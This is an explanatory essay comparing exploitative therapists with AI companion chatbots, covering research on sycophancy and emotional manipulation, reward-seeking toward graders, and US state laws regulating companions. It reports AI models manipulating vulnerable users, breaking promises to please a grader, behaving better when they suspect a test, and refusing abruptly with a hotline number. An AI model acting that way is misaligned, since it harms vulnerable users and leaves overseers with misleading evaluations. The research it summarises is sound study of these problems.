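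But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, people preferred the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, even when the user had made an unfounded moral or interpersonal claim. A company that trained on such votes could teach its chatbot to take the user's side in quarrels. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, so how a company collects its ratings matters.

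The same team also trained a small Llama model using scores from a language model. When the scoring instructions favored values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, inappropriate agreement ended up about 3 points higher than when the instructions played those values down. The effect is small, and the team had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. Still, well-meant instructions to reward empathy are a more believable source of trouble than users who approve of responses encouraging them to steal.

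A model may also learn to follow the grader, meaning whatever scores it, over its users or developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing and keeping an explicit promise.

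A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate comparison, a model trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as responsive to the grader as the same model without that training.

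These results come from coding tasks and from versions of o3 that the public never used. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model might reason about graders in such tasks but simply try to satisfy the user in ordinary chat. In a companion app, though, the user may be the grader, so a model that has learned to please its grader would serve users well only when their ratings reflected their interests. But in experiments, people who received sycophantic advice rated it highly.

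### One exploited patient among many

A lovesick therapist who exploits one patient could still get honest recommendations from the others, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of its users would get similar ones from the other 98%. Average satisfaction is a poor safeguard in both cases because the harm is concentrated in atypical patients and users.

The chatbot's excuses also resemble those of therapists who exploit patients. When Williams and colleagues let the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes while planning to deceive them. A lovesick therapist similarly mistakes his own needs for the patient's. But a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, so this is weak evidence of self-deception, or of any intention.

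Therapists and models differ, however, in how their victims are selected. A therapist's lapse may depend on a divorce, a loss of confidence and which patient happens to arrive that month. A model tends to respond in the same way to everyone who supplies the same cues, so researchers can test it with matched users. Williams and colleagues showed one trained model two users who were almost identical except for their character traits, and compared the answers. This test could not have been run on Hartogs, because Julie Roy could not have been sent to him twice, once depressed and once not. A company could run these tests on its own chatbot before releasing it, though it would have to guess which cues to vary.

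Nobody profited from the simulated users either, so the chatbot manipulated them without exploiting them.

### Tests of counselling and companionship

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the only one of the main tests judged entirely by people trained in counselling. Seven peer counsellors instructed models to act as therapists and held 110 sessions as their clients. Three licensed psychologists reviewed 27 more sessions, in which a model wrote the next reply at points in real counselling conversations. The team counted a reply as a failure if it breached professional standards, and sorted the failures into 15 kinds under five headings: poor understanding of the client's circumstances, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, discrimination, and poor handling of crises.

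One of the study's headings, deceptive empathy, covers phrases such as "I hear you" and "I understand" that create a false sense of emotional connection. This heading is the closest to the therapist cases, because a patient who feels understood is more willing to confide and obey. Most of the others describe incompetence. The study tested older models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3, so it gives no failure rate for current ones. It also had no human counsellors for comparison. It is most useful as a list of things to look for.

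In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) gave four models 368 single messages based on Reddit posts about AI companionship, such as a user saying that only the chatbot understands them. They then used a language model, Qwen-3, to identify replies that encouraged attachment, through flattery, claims to human-like qualities, attempts to prolong the conversation or discouragement of other relationships. They also used it to identify replies that set limits, for instance by suggesting human help.

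All four models encouraged attachment more than they set limits, Google's Gemma 3 the most and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least. Replies that isolated the user, one of the clearest warning signs in the therapist cases, were the rarest kind. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer limits as users become more vulnerable, but this pattern fits some models better than others. Claude Sonnet 4 was the firmest when users proposed intimacy and among the least firm when they described distress, whereas o3-mini set limits fairly often with distressed users.

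Newer models still score worse than people on these measures. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, applied them to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and to human supporters in an existing collection of conversations. Three language models judged the replies. Every model agreed with users more and did more to keep them talking than the human supporters did. The comparison is rough because the models' conversations and the human ones were about different things, but few other tests have any human baseline.

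*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models in 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated users, in Chinese and English. The simulated users confided more if the chatbot earned their trust and withdrew if it judged, lectured or rushed them. Three models from different companies rated the chatbots on ten skills from 1 to 10 and separately flagged harmful habits. In English, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 8.27, closely followed by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, while GPT-4o scored 5.83. Two of the three models built for role-play finished in the bottom four.

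The most common failure was warmth without substance, such as empty encouragement. Models recognised feelings well but were weaker at challenging a user tactfully. This supports the finding from Reddit posts that a strong bond with a chatbot is weak evidence that it helps. However, the leaderboard leaves out penalties for harmful habits, which can be large. Claude Haiku 4.5's basic score fell from 0.78 to 0.55 out of 1 once the judges' penalties were counted.

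CompanionBench also measures how deeply users confide, and counts deeper disclosure as a success if the chatbot has earned it. That is reasonable in therapy, but an exploitative therapist also begins by earning trust. A high score shows that a model is good at getting users to confide in it, but doesn't show what the model or its company will do with what they disclose.

### Delusions, newer models and changing products

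*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examines 56 conversations between ChatGPT and a simulated user who expressed conspiracy theories, manic ideas or pseudoscience. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded the conversations for flattery, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions. In the ordinary chat app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much of this behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still flattered the user nearly once per reply.

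A test result applies only to the product tested and the time of the test. The app gave quite different results from the programming interface that most researchers use. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the interface as in the app, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the interface. When GPT-5 was tested through the interface in August 2025, bad behaviour was about ten times as common as good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help, but by October good behaviour was far more common than bad behaviour.

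For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts from the real chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions, then used 16 models to generate new replies to the users' messages. GPT-5.1 judged whether each reply showed a given behaviour. The table shows the percentage of replies that did.

| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
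|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| The original chats | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

The original chats look so bad partly because the researchers chose excerpts in which the chatbot had misbehaved. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, did much better when it answered the same messages again. Its new replies are therefore the fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4 still improves on them greatly. Newer models don't always do better, though. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 62% of its replies, compared with 48% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

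Liu and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models from their own company, so an AI judge from OpenAI may have favoured OpenAI's models. The bias they measured was only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, so it is unlikely to explain differences as large as those in the table.

### Memory and long conversations

Memory can make chatbots' answers more sycophantic, although in experiments with people it did little to make chatbots more persuasive or better liked. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave five models either the students' conversations or a short profile drawn from those conversations. The models answered requests for advice from people asking whether they had behaved badly, and another model judged whether each answer acknowledged any wrongdoing by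 the person.

With the profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45% more likely to side with the user, Claude Sonnet 4 was 33% more likely, and GPT-4.1 Mini was 16% more likely. GPT-5.1's behavior did not change significantly, so memory does not always have this effect.

Some of that extra agreement might have been justified, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted it as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Personal conversations with somebody else also increased it, while a long analytical text reduced it slightly. This suggests that the personal content of a conversation, and not merely its length, makes models more agreeable. But Jain and colleagues found that two models became more agreeable even after artificial conversations that revealed nothing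 about the user.

Memory also lets a chatbot flatter users in a different way, by confirming things it has no record of. One test in *OP-Bench* (2026) checks for this using plausible but false memories. A user who is unsure what a partner once said could become falsely confident about it.

A long conversation can weaken a model's safeguards even if the user's latest message stays the same. Moore and colleagues could not tell from the chat logs they studied whether romantic messages and claims of sentience lengthened conversations or resulted from their length. DelusionEval can test the effect of length by adding earlier messages while keeping the latest one the same. For GPT-5.4, every 100 extra messages raised romantic and other relationship-building behaviour by about 6 points and delusional content by about 4, with no clear effect on sycophancy. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which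 the model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%.

A user's earlier disclosures can also affect how a model replies. Kwok and colleagues had simulated users make the same kind of remark after either many intimate disclosures or few. The replies differed significantly in 14% of comparisons, most often in whether the model accepted the user's account. More intimacy did not always lead to more agreement. After many deep disclosures, one model described a user's focus on work and climbing as a "shield" against their real feelings, though the user had just presented it as an ordinary choice.

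These effects weakened when the conversation turned to lighter subjects, but they often persisted. After a user mentioned panic attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol brought them up again when the user only needed to find a project rubric. A good therapist might also remember the panic attacks, and the study did not test whether users would find the reminder kind or intrusive. But a tactful listener would let the subject drop when users stopped confiding, and that was when the study found the most consistent differences between models and human supporters.

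### What the tests miss

Simulated users are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but they can't show whether a real person would have been harmed. A simulated user does not get lonely, run out of money or come back next month. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while apparently typing throughout, and ChatGPT went along with it.

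Most of the tests are also too short to detect slow escalation. INTIMA uses single messages, and CompanionBench uses 20 turns and a summary of any earlier sessions. Judith Daire's psychiatrist took years to go from an embrace to sex. DelusionEval covers longer conversations but does not use the memory features of commercial chatbots. In every excerpt, the model under test continues a conversation that another model wrote, so it has no chance to keep the conversation from reaching that point.

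Some models recognise that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models, including GPT-5.5, treating the study's conflict between grader and user as a trap and choosing the answer they expected evaluators to want. Models may also have been able to tell that DelusionEval was a test, because its anonymisation software inserted full names and professional titles into casual chats. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, as a therapist might when a supervisor is in the room.

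Scoring can also make a model look worse than it is. INTIMA counts follow-up questions that go beyond what the user needs as a way of retaining users, though therapists ask such questions deliberately. DelusionEval, like the study of chat logs it grew out of, counts summaries of what the user has said as sycophancy. Such scoring ignores context, as did the licensing boards that Gutheil and Gabbard criticised. "I'm always here to listen" may comfort someone who can't sleep but encourage dependence in someone who has stopped seeing friends. Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly address this problem by checking whether agreement was warranted. But a judge would need to know how the user had been living for the past few months to tell comfort from dependence, and the transcript may not contain that information.

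## Rules of conduct that could carry over to AI

Professional rules forbid therapists from certain conduct, such as sleeping with a patient, even if the patient welcomes it. Such rules are attractive for chatbots because someone reading a transcript can see whether a chatbot begged a user to stay, but can rarely tell whether it was comforting the user or making them dependent.

Six of these rules could plausibly apply to AI, and four American state laws already contain parts of them. The laws differ most in which chatbots they cover. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. This definition probably covers general assistants, since the exemptions are for single-purpose bots, such as those for customer service.

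The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) is narrower. It covers only systems that remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue. It exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, and the maker of a general assistant could try to claim that exemption even though many people confide in the assistant.

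The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), enacted as HB 452, covers only chatbots that hold therapy-like conversations and that a reasonable person would expect to provide therapy. It therefore does not cover most companion apps.

In September 2026, California added Adam's Law (SB 1119), named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The law protects children, but a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the same protections (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Most of the new duties are delayed until July 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

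| | New York's companion law | SB 243 (California) | Adam's Law (California) | HB 452 (Utah) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | All users | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Children, or everyone if the company does not determine ages | Users of mental health chatbots |
| Notice that it is an AI | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | Always for known minors, otherwise only if a reasonable person would be misled | Yes, repeated in long conversations | Before first use, after a week away and on request |
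| Advertising and data | No rule | No rule | No sale of data, and no adverts targeted using personal details from chats | No sale of what users type, and almost no advertising based on it |
| Claims to have feelings | No rule | No rule | Barred | No rule |
| Time | No limit | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | One hour per session and two hours a day by default | No limit |
| Warning before a service closes | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

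### Clarity of role

A therapist must not leave a patient unsure whether the therapist is acting as a doctor, a friend or an employer. Dr Freeman described swimming parties as group therapy, and Isaac Herschkopf ran his patient's company while treating him. For a chatbot, the first step in making its role clear is to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

New York requires a notice to every user of an AI companion, but the notice only has to say that the user is not communicating with a human (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). California's SB 243 requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled, and it does not explain how to apply that test. An app that openly sells artificial companions may never have to show an adult the notice. Utah's rule usefully adds that a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks. The software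 agent that won people's trust over WhatsApp denied being an AI, which a rule like Utah's would forbid.

Notices do much less about attachment, which often develops in people who know that a companion is software. A three-hour reminder will reach few of them, since the average session on companion platforms lasts three and a half minutes by one estimate. It will reach the heaviest users, who may need it most but are also the least likely to learn anything from it.

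The patients in the therapist cases all knew that their therapist was human, but they were confused about what the therapist was for. A more informative notice would say who pays for the chatbot, whether its maker can read the conversation, and that it isn't a therapist. Adam's Law partly addresses this for children by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from trying to diagnose or treat them unless it is a regulated medical device. However, the point at which a chatbot starts treating anxiety is hard to define, so a company that wants to avoid lawsuits might stop its chatbot from calming a teenager before an exam.

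### No second interest

Under a rule that the fee is the only material gain a therapist may take from treatment, Herschkopf's use of his patient's summer house was wrong, and so was another psychiatrist's sale of two boats to a patient. Nobody has to decide whether the patient got a fair price. A chatbot company that charges a subscription is in the therapist's position. Advertising, selling data and setting targets for how long people stay would each give the company an interest beyond the fee.

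Utah's HB 452 comes closest to the clinical rule. A company may not sell what users type, share it with third parties, or use it to choose which products to advertise or how to present the adverts. The company may still show clearly labelled adverts and, under strict privacy rules, give a contractor the health information it needs to keep the chatbot working.

Under one exception, which a therapist would find odd, the company may use what someone has typed to decide whether to show an advert for the chatbot itself. It could therefore offer a paid upgrade just after a user had described a terrible day, as long as it did not tailor the advert's presentation to what the user had said. The clinical rule should prevent a therapist from selling extra sessions to a patient at her lowest moment.

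Adam's Law has a different weak point. It bars companies from selling a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot or using personal information from a chat to target adverts, but it lets them use a child's "expressed interest in goods or services" during the session. A girl who asks about running shoes may see an advert for them. If she asks about diet pills because she hates her body, she expresses both a product interest and a vulnerability, and the company has to decide which to treat it as.

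Some companies have adopted parts of the rule voluntarily. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, it said it would not sell users' data to advertisers, would keep adverts away from sensitive subjects such as mental health, and did not optimise for time spent in the app. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would not carry adverts. Both companies can change these policies when they need money, which is one reason to have a law.

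Engagement targets are the hardest second interest to forbid. According to a 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards and encouraging greater use. Industry groups opposed the bill, and neither provision is in the enacted text. A ban would have been difficult to apply because every company measures use, and a chatbot that becomes more helpful will also become more popular. It would also have missed some of the danger, since a model trained only to win approval learned to manipulate the few simulated users who rewarded it.

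The law professor Jack Balkin proposed a broader solution in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Doctors and lawyers owe their clients loyalty because clients must reveal sensitive information and can't easily check how it is used. Balkin argued that people depend on online companies in a similar way, so these companies should owe them a fiduciary duty too. The duty would be lighter than a doctor's. A company could still make money from personal data, but it could not use the data to betray the people who supplied it.

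Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If the company's profits depend on holding people's attention and collecting their data, they argued, loyalty to users would require it to work against its own business. They expected courts to resolve this conflict by making the duty to users weak, and they feared that the proposal would distract from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies. Balkin answered that directors have to obey the law even when that costs shareholders money.

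Balkin is right about the law, but Khan and Pozen are probably right about practice. Balkin's analogy applies better to a chatbot that users confide in than to a search engine, and a fiduciary duty would cover abuses that nobody has listed yet. But a company under constant pressure to betray its users is a poor candidate for a general duty of loyalty. Utah's approach removes some of the temptation, and an investigator can more easily check whether a company sold its users' data than whether it was loyal to them.

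### Limits on self-disclosure

Therapists may mention their own lives for the patient's benefit, but they should not burden patients with their finances, dreams or desires. The rule protects patients from having to look after a lovesick therapist. A chatbot comes closest to this kind of disclosure when it claims to love, need or miss the user.

The rule forbids a therapist who has fallen in love with a patient from using those feelings to hold on to the patient, even if the feelings are real. It could therefore apply to a chatbot even if no one knows whether the chatbot feels anything. Legislators have tended to focus instead on whether users are told the truth. A bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2025) would have required the AI notice to add that the program cannot feel human emotion, but the law now in force doesn't.

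Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. The law sensibly does not require the chatbot to deny these things. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 treats the model's moral status as deeply uncertain, so requiring a denial would force the company to have Claude state as fact something the company does not claim to know.

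Other items in Adam's Law are closer to the clinical rule. They cover simulated romance, claims to understand the child through a special relationship, and suggestions that the child needs to return often. Another covers requests for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". That item might not cover a companion like the AI boyfriend whose quarrels used up a woman's free messages, because such a companion could cost its user money without asking for any.

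More surprisingly, the enacted list has no item for telling a child to stop seeing a friend. *A Victory for Children*, the California State Senate's press release about the bill, describes it as covering manipulative outputs that promote isolation from friends and family. The list does cover discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult, and encouraging a child to hide their use of the chatbot. Herschkopf did much of his damage by separating Marty Markowitz from his sister, so encouraging isolation deserves its own item.

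Extending the whole list to adults would ban the product many of them pay for. At least one user took comfort from a companion's story that she knew was invented. A narrower rule could let a companion say "I love you" to an adult who wants that, but forbid it from giving its supposed feelings as a reason to stay, pay or reveal something.

Even that would miss the most effective reply in the farewell experiment, a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. The hint expressed no feeling, so regulators would also need companies to report how long people stay after saying goodbye.

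### Limits on time and availability

A session that ends on time stops a therapist from taking over a patient's life, as Eugene Landy did with Brian Wilson's. Gutheil and Gabbard explain that it can also help the patient, because many people find it easier to relive something painful if they know it will last only for a set period.

Therapists disagree about how available to be between sessions, especially to patients with borderline personality disorder. Some consider phone calls necessary because these patients cannot comfort themselves by remembering the therapist, and may panic and hurt themselves. Others think such calls make treatment worse, and have patients agree at the start to call only in an emergency. A chatbot that answers all night gives everyone unrestricted access, without identifying who would be better off with limits.

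The laws address time spent with chatbots mostly through reminders and limits. SB 243 requires companies to suggest a break every three hours to users they know are minors. Adam's Law replaces this with limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off push notifications. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the new limits do not begin until 1 July 2027. If the repeal of the SB 243 rule follows the usual date, no California law will require break reminders for children in the first half of 2027.

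There is little direct evidence on whether such measures work for chatbots, and the evidence from other products is discouraging. TikTok showed teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes, which they could dismiss with a passcode. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024.

Compulsory limits may also have mixed results. In 2019, China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined records of about seven billion hours of play and found no fall in heavy gaming afterwards. The records didn't identify which players were minors, so a fall among them could have gone unnoticed. California's limits apply to each company's chatbots separately, so a teenager who reaches the limit can open another company's app.

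Time may also be the wrong thing to limit. People in the month-long British trial became more attached to a warm chatbot in sessions too short for a one-hour limit to affect. Asking people to give up ChatGPT for two weeks made them slightly less lonely, but that is a much larger intervention than a break reminder.

The companies' own principles put less weight on time. Anthropic's constitution says that reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This standard resembles the distinction between what people want and what they want to want. Claude may give emotional support, but it should show that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

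In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is care, which includes following relevant professional norms. The new version also explains how models should use memories to help infer what a person wants, so a model could in principle detect that someone who had meant to talk less was talking more.

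These principles suit people better than a timer does, because someone who talks for two hours after a funeral may be in no danger of dependence. But the principles are much harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Dependence is nearly always a difficult case, because each request for comfort is reasonable in itself. Writing down a principle also does not ensure that a model follows it, and Anthropic's own figures on sycophancy show that Claude does not always put the user's interests first.

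### Confidentiality and its exceptions

A therapist may not repeat what a patient says or use it for other purposes. Otherwise patients would hold back, and a dishonest therapist could profit from them, as one did by buying shares after hearing about a transfer. The most famous exception to confidentiality comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises such a danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

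Legal privilege lets patients keep their conversations with a therapist out of court. The US Supreme Court recognised it for federal cases in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), reasoning that therapy depends on trust and that fear of disclosure would stop people from talking. Privilege belongs to the patient, who can give it up.

Conversations with chatbots have no comparable privilege. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose data. A court would probably treat someone who uses a chatbot as a therapist the same way. Deleted chats may also be retained, as when a court order in a copyright case brought by The New York Times made OpenAI keep deleted ChatGPT conversations for several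 months in 2025.

Utah's ban on selling and sharing what users type is a form of confidentiality, though it does not stop a court from demanding the records. Adam's Law limits what a company may do with a child's data and requires memory of earlier conversations to be off by default. That makes it harder for a chatbot to exploit what a child has revealed, but a chatbot that does not remember a girl's eating disorder might help her plan a diet. The law allows for this by exempting information needed for the child's safety.

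The exceptions are as difficult for companies as they are for therapists. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that a company will have to alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the enacted text is less strict. When the company finds a credible and imminent threat, it may either notify a parent with a linked account or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It should not notify a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. If the company learns that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

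The problem from *Tarasoff* arises more directly when a user may be a danger to other people. Months before a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI banned the shooter's ChatGPT account but did not tell the police. A therapist knows the patient and sees a few dozen people a week, while a company has to pick out the real threats from many millions of conversations full of fiction, jokes and passing anger. Any rule that catches most of those threats will also get many harmless users reported to the police.

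A full privilege for chatbot conversations would therefore be hard to justify. It would have to separate confiding from shopping and coding within a single conversation, and it would protect people who used a chatbot to plan crimes. It could also obstruct states' cases against chatbot companies, because a satisfied user might refuse to release the records. A narrower privilege for products that meet Utah's definition of a mental health chatbot would avoid some of these problems, but it would leave out the general assistants that most people confide in.

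### Ending without abandonment

Therapists may end treatment, but they should not abandon a patient who still needs help. They give notice, discuss the ending and suggest another therapist. Renatus Hartogs did the opposite when Julie Roy begged him to take her back. Under the same rule, a chatbot company would need to announce a closure well in advance, let users keep their conversations and help those in distress find support.

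OpenAI retired GPT-4o twice, which makes it a useful test case. In August 2025 the company replaced the model in ChatGPT with GPT-5, with almost no warning. Many users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that feedback from people who liked the model's warmth had helped shape its successors.

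Two weeks is short notice by a therapist's standards, particularly for people who have confided in the same model for a year. The 0.1% of ChatGPT users affected could be several hundred thousand people, and they had chosen the older model over newer ones.

OpenAI still had good reasons to retire GPT-4o, since its newer models responded much better to delusional messages. A licensing board removes a harmful therapist from practice even if some patients love him. Those patients still need a proper ending to their therapy, and perhaps more help than others, because they are losing someone they trusted and may also learn that the trust was misplaced.

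Small companies have closed their companion apps. In *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks studied users of Soulmate, an app that shut down in 2023. Some grieved as they would for a person, while others tried to rebuild their companion on another service. The makers of Dot, another companion app, announced its closure in September 2025 and gave users about a month to request their data. None of the four state laws required them to give users that time.

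A therapist who retires must keep patients' records secure for a set period and arrange for someone to look after them. The bankruptcy of Character.AI's maker showed that a failing chatbot company may instead have a reason to sell its users' conversations. A sensible rule would require users' agreement before any transfer and delete the conversations of those who don't agree, apart from records that injured users may need as evidence. Users should also be able to export their conversations in a form that another service can read, although an export can recreate a companion only roughly if the original model is no longer available.

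Such a rule would cost companies money when they can least afford it. A bankrupt company can't pay for months of support, and no company should have to run an unsafe model because people miss it. Legislators could ask for money in advance, as some do with firms that sell prepaid funerals, or require less of small companies. They would also have to consider what a companion tells users before it shuts down. It could give plenty of notice and still exploit them by spending its last month saying how much it will miss them and offering a discount on its successor.

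### Rules that leave people alone

Any of these rules can do harm if a company applies it too rigidly. Gutheil and Gabbard warn that strict abstinence is "neither desirable nor possible", because frustrating all of a patient's wishes also affects them powerfully. The patient whose trainee analyst would not ask about her sick baby left treatment, although the analyst had broken no rule about boundaries.

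They also describe a therapist who set a limit well. A distressed patient jumped from her chair, knelt at his feet and took his hand, asking whether he understood how awful things had been. He told her gently that what was happening was interesting but wasn't therapy, and asked her to go back to her chair. She did, and they talked about it. He refused the physical contact but continued the conversation, unlike a chatbot that answers a desperate message with a hotline number and then ends the chat.

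Parents and specialists who reviewed young people's real conversations with Character.AI wanted something similar. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran five pilot interviews, then interviewed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. Participants preferred soft stops, such as a prompt to reflect or a gradual increase in emotional distance, over abrupt refusals.

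The parents and specialists disagreed about when to intervene. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, whereas the specialists looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm. The study collected adults' views on what would help and did not test soft stops on young people. Still, the specialists' approach is closer to clinical practice. It depends on some memory of earlier conversations, which Adam's Law turns off by default.

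California's governor raised a related worry in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots. In his veto message, quoted in a later analysis by the California Legislature, he called the conduct the bill targeted abhorrent but warned against rules that "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". Adam's Law calls for only "reasonable measures" against most of the conduct it lists. But that list includes encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and a nervous company may respond by making its chatbot change the subject whenever a child is sad.

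The time limits could do similar harm. A boy who begins to talk about suicide in the 59th minute has one minute left, and the text contains no explicit exception for him. The crisis provisions would require a referral, and a parent could have extended the limit in advance. But if no parent has linked an account, nobody can change the settings, so the strictest limits apply to children whose parents are least involved.

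If the child was at risk, a better rule would keep the chatbot in the conversation past the time limit until the child had reached a person who could help. This would need a safeguard other than a timer, because a child who learns that talking about self-harm keeps the companion available has a reason to talk about it. Therapists who take calls between sessions face the same problem and handle it by discussing the calls with the patient.

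## Supervision, licensing and complaints: their record and their use for AI

Renatus Hartogs and Isaac Herschkopf both held licences while they exploited their patients. A rule protects patients only if somebody notices when a therapist breaks it and can act. The professions rely on training, supervision, complaints and licensing for this. Lawmakers have begun to adapt some of these institutions to AI, but none has worked well enough among therapists to copy unchanged.

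### Training and self-monitoring

In 1990, the psychiatrists Richard Epstein and Robert Simon published the Exploitation Index, a questionnaire for therapists about their own conduct. Therapists answer 32 questions about how often they do things like send patients on errands, expect patients to sympathise with their troubles, or use what patients tell them for financial gain. Honest answers from the therapist who had his lunch fetched, or the one who bought shares after hearing about a transfer, would have shown that something was wrong.

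In a follow-up survey published in 1992, 532 psychiatrists completed the index. About 43% said that at least one question had alerted them to a possible boundary violation, and 29% said the index had led them to make a specific change in how they worked. The index evidently made some well-meaning therapists think, but the survey did not measure whether their patients were any safer. A therapist who knowingly exploited patients would also gain nothing by admitting it.

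Gabbard once hoped that teaching clinicians to recognise small early breaches would prevent serious ones, but by the time of the talk described in Psychiatric News' *Clinicians Need to Be Sensitive to Patient-Doctor Boundaries, Says Gabbard* (2016), he considered that hope naïve. Some of the clinicians he had evaluated were respected, had no earlier ethics problems and knew the rules, but had persuaded themselves that their own case was an exception. Some claimed that only sex could have prevented a patient's suicide, and others felt that a blameless career entitled them to one small lapse. Gabbard saw the clinicians whom education had failed to stop, so his experience shows that education is not enough, though it may still have stopped others.

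The closest thing a chatbot has to ethics training is the principles and examples its developers train it on, and these have a similar weakness. When Williams and colleagues added safety examples to their chatbot's training, it kept manipulating the users who rewarded it. Developers could also have a model question itself before each reply, much as therapists question themselves with the Exploitation Index. But this chatbot might well have approved its harmful replies, because it nearly always justified them as good for the user.

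A version of the index would probably be more useful for the company's staff. It could ask whether the company offers upgrades to users who have just described a terrible day, or whether anyone has checked how people fare after a year with the product. An outsider could check the answers against the company's records, which is rarely possible with a therapist's answers.

### Supervision and the therapist's version of events

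Psychiatric Times' *Prevention of Boundary Violations* calls isolation perhaps the greatest risk in a therapist's career. Therapy needs privacy, so a therapist who begins to desire a patient has nobody else in the room to dispute the idea that hugs and free sessions will make up for the bad parenting the patient received. Gabbard came to think that the best prevention is regular consultation, in which a therapist discusses cases with a respected colleague even when nothing seems wrong. Some therapists do this in groups, and others take turns with one colleague. A consultant who knows how the therapist usually works can notice when that changes with a particular patient.

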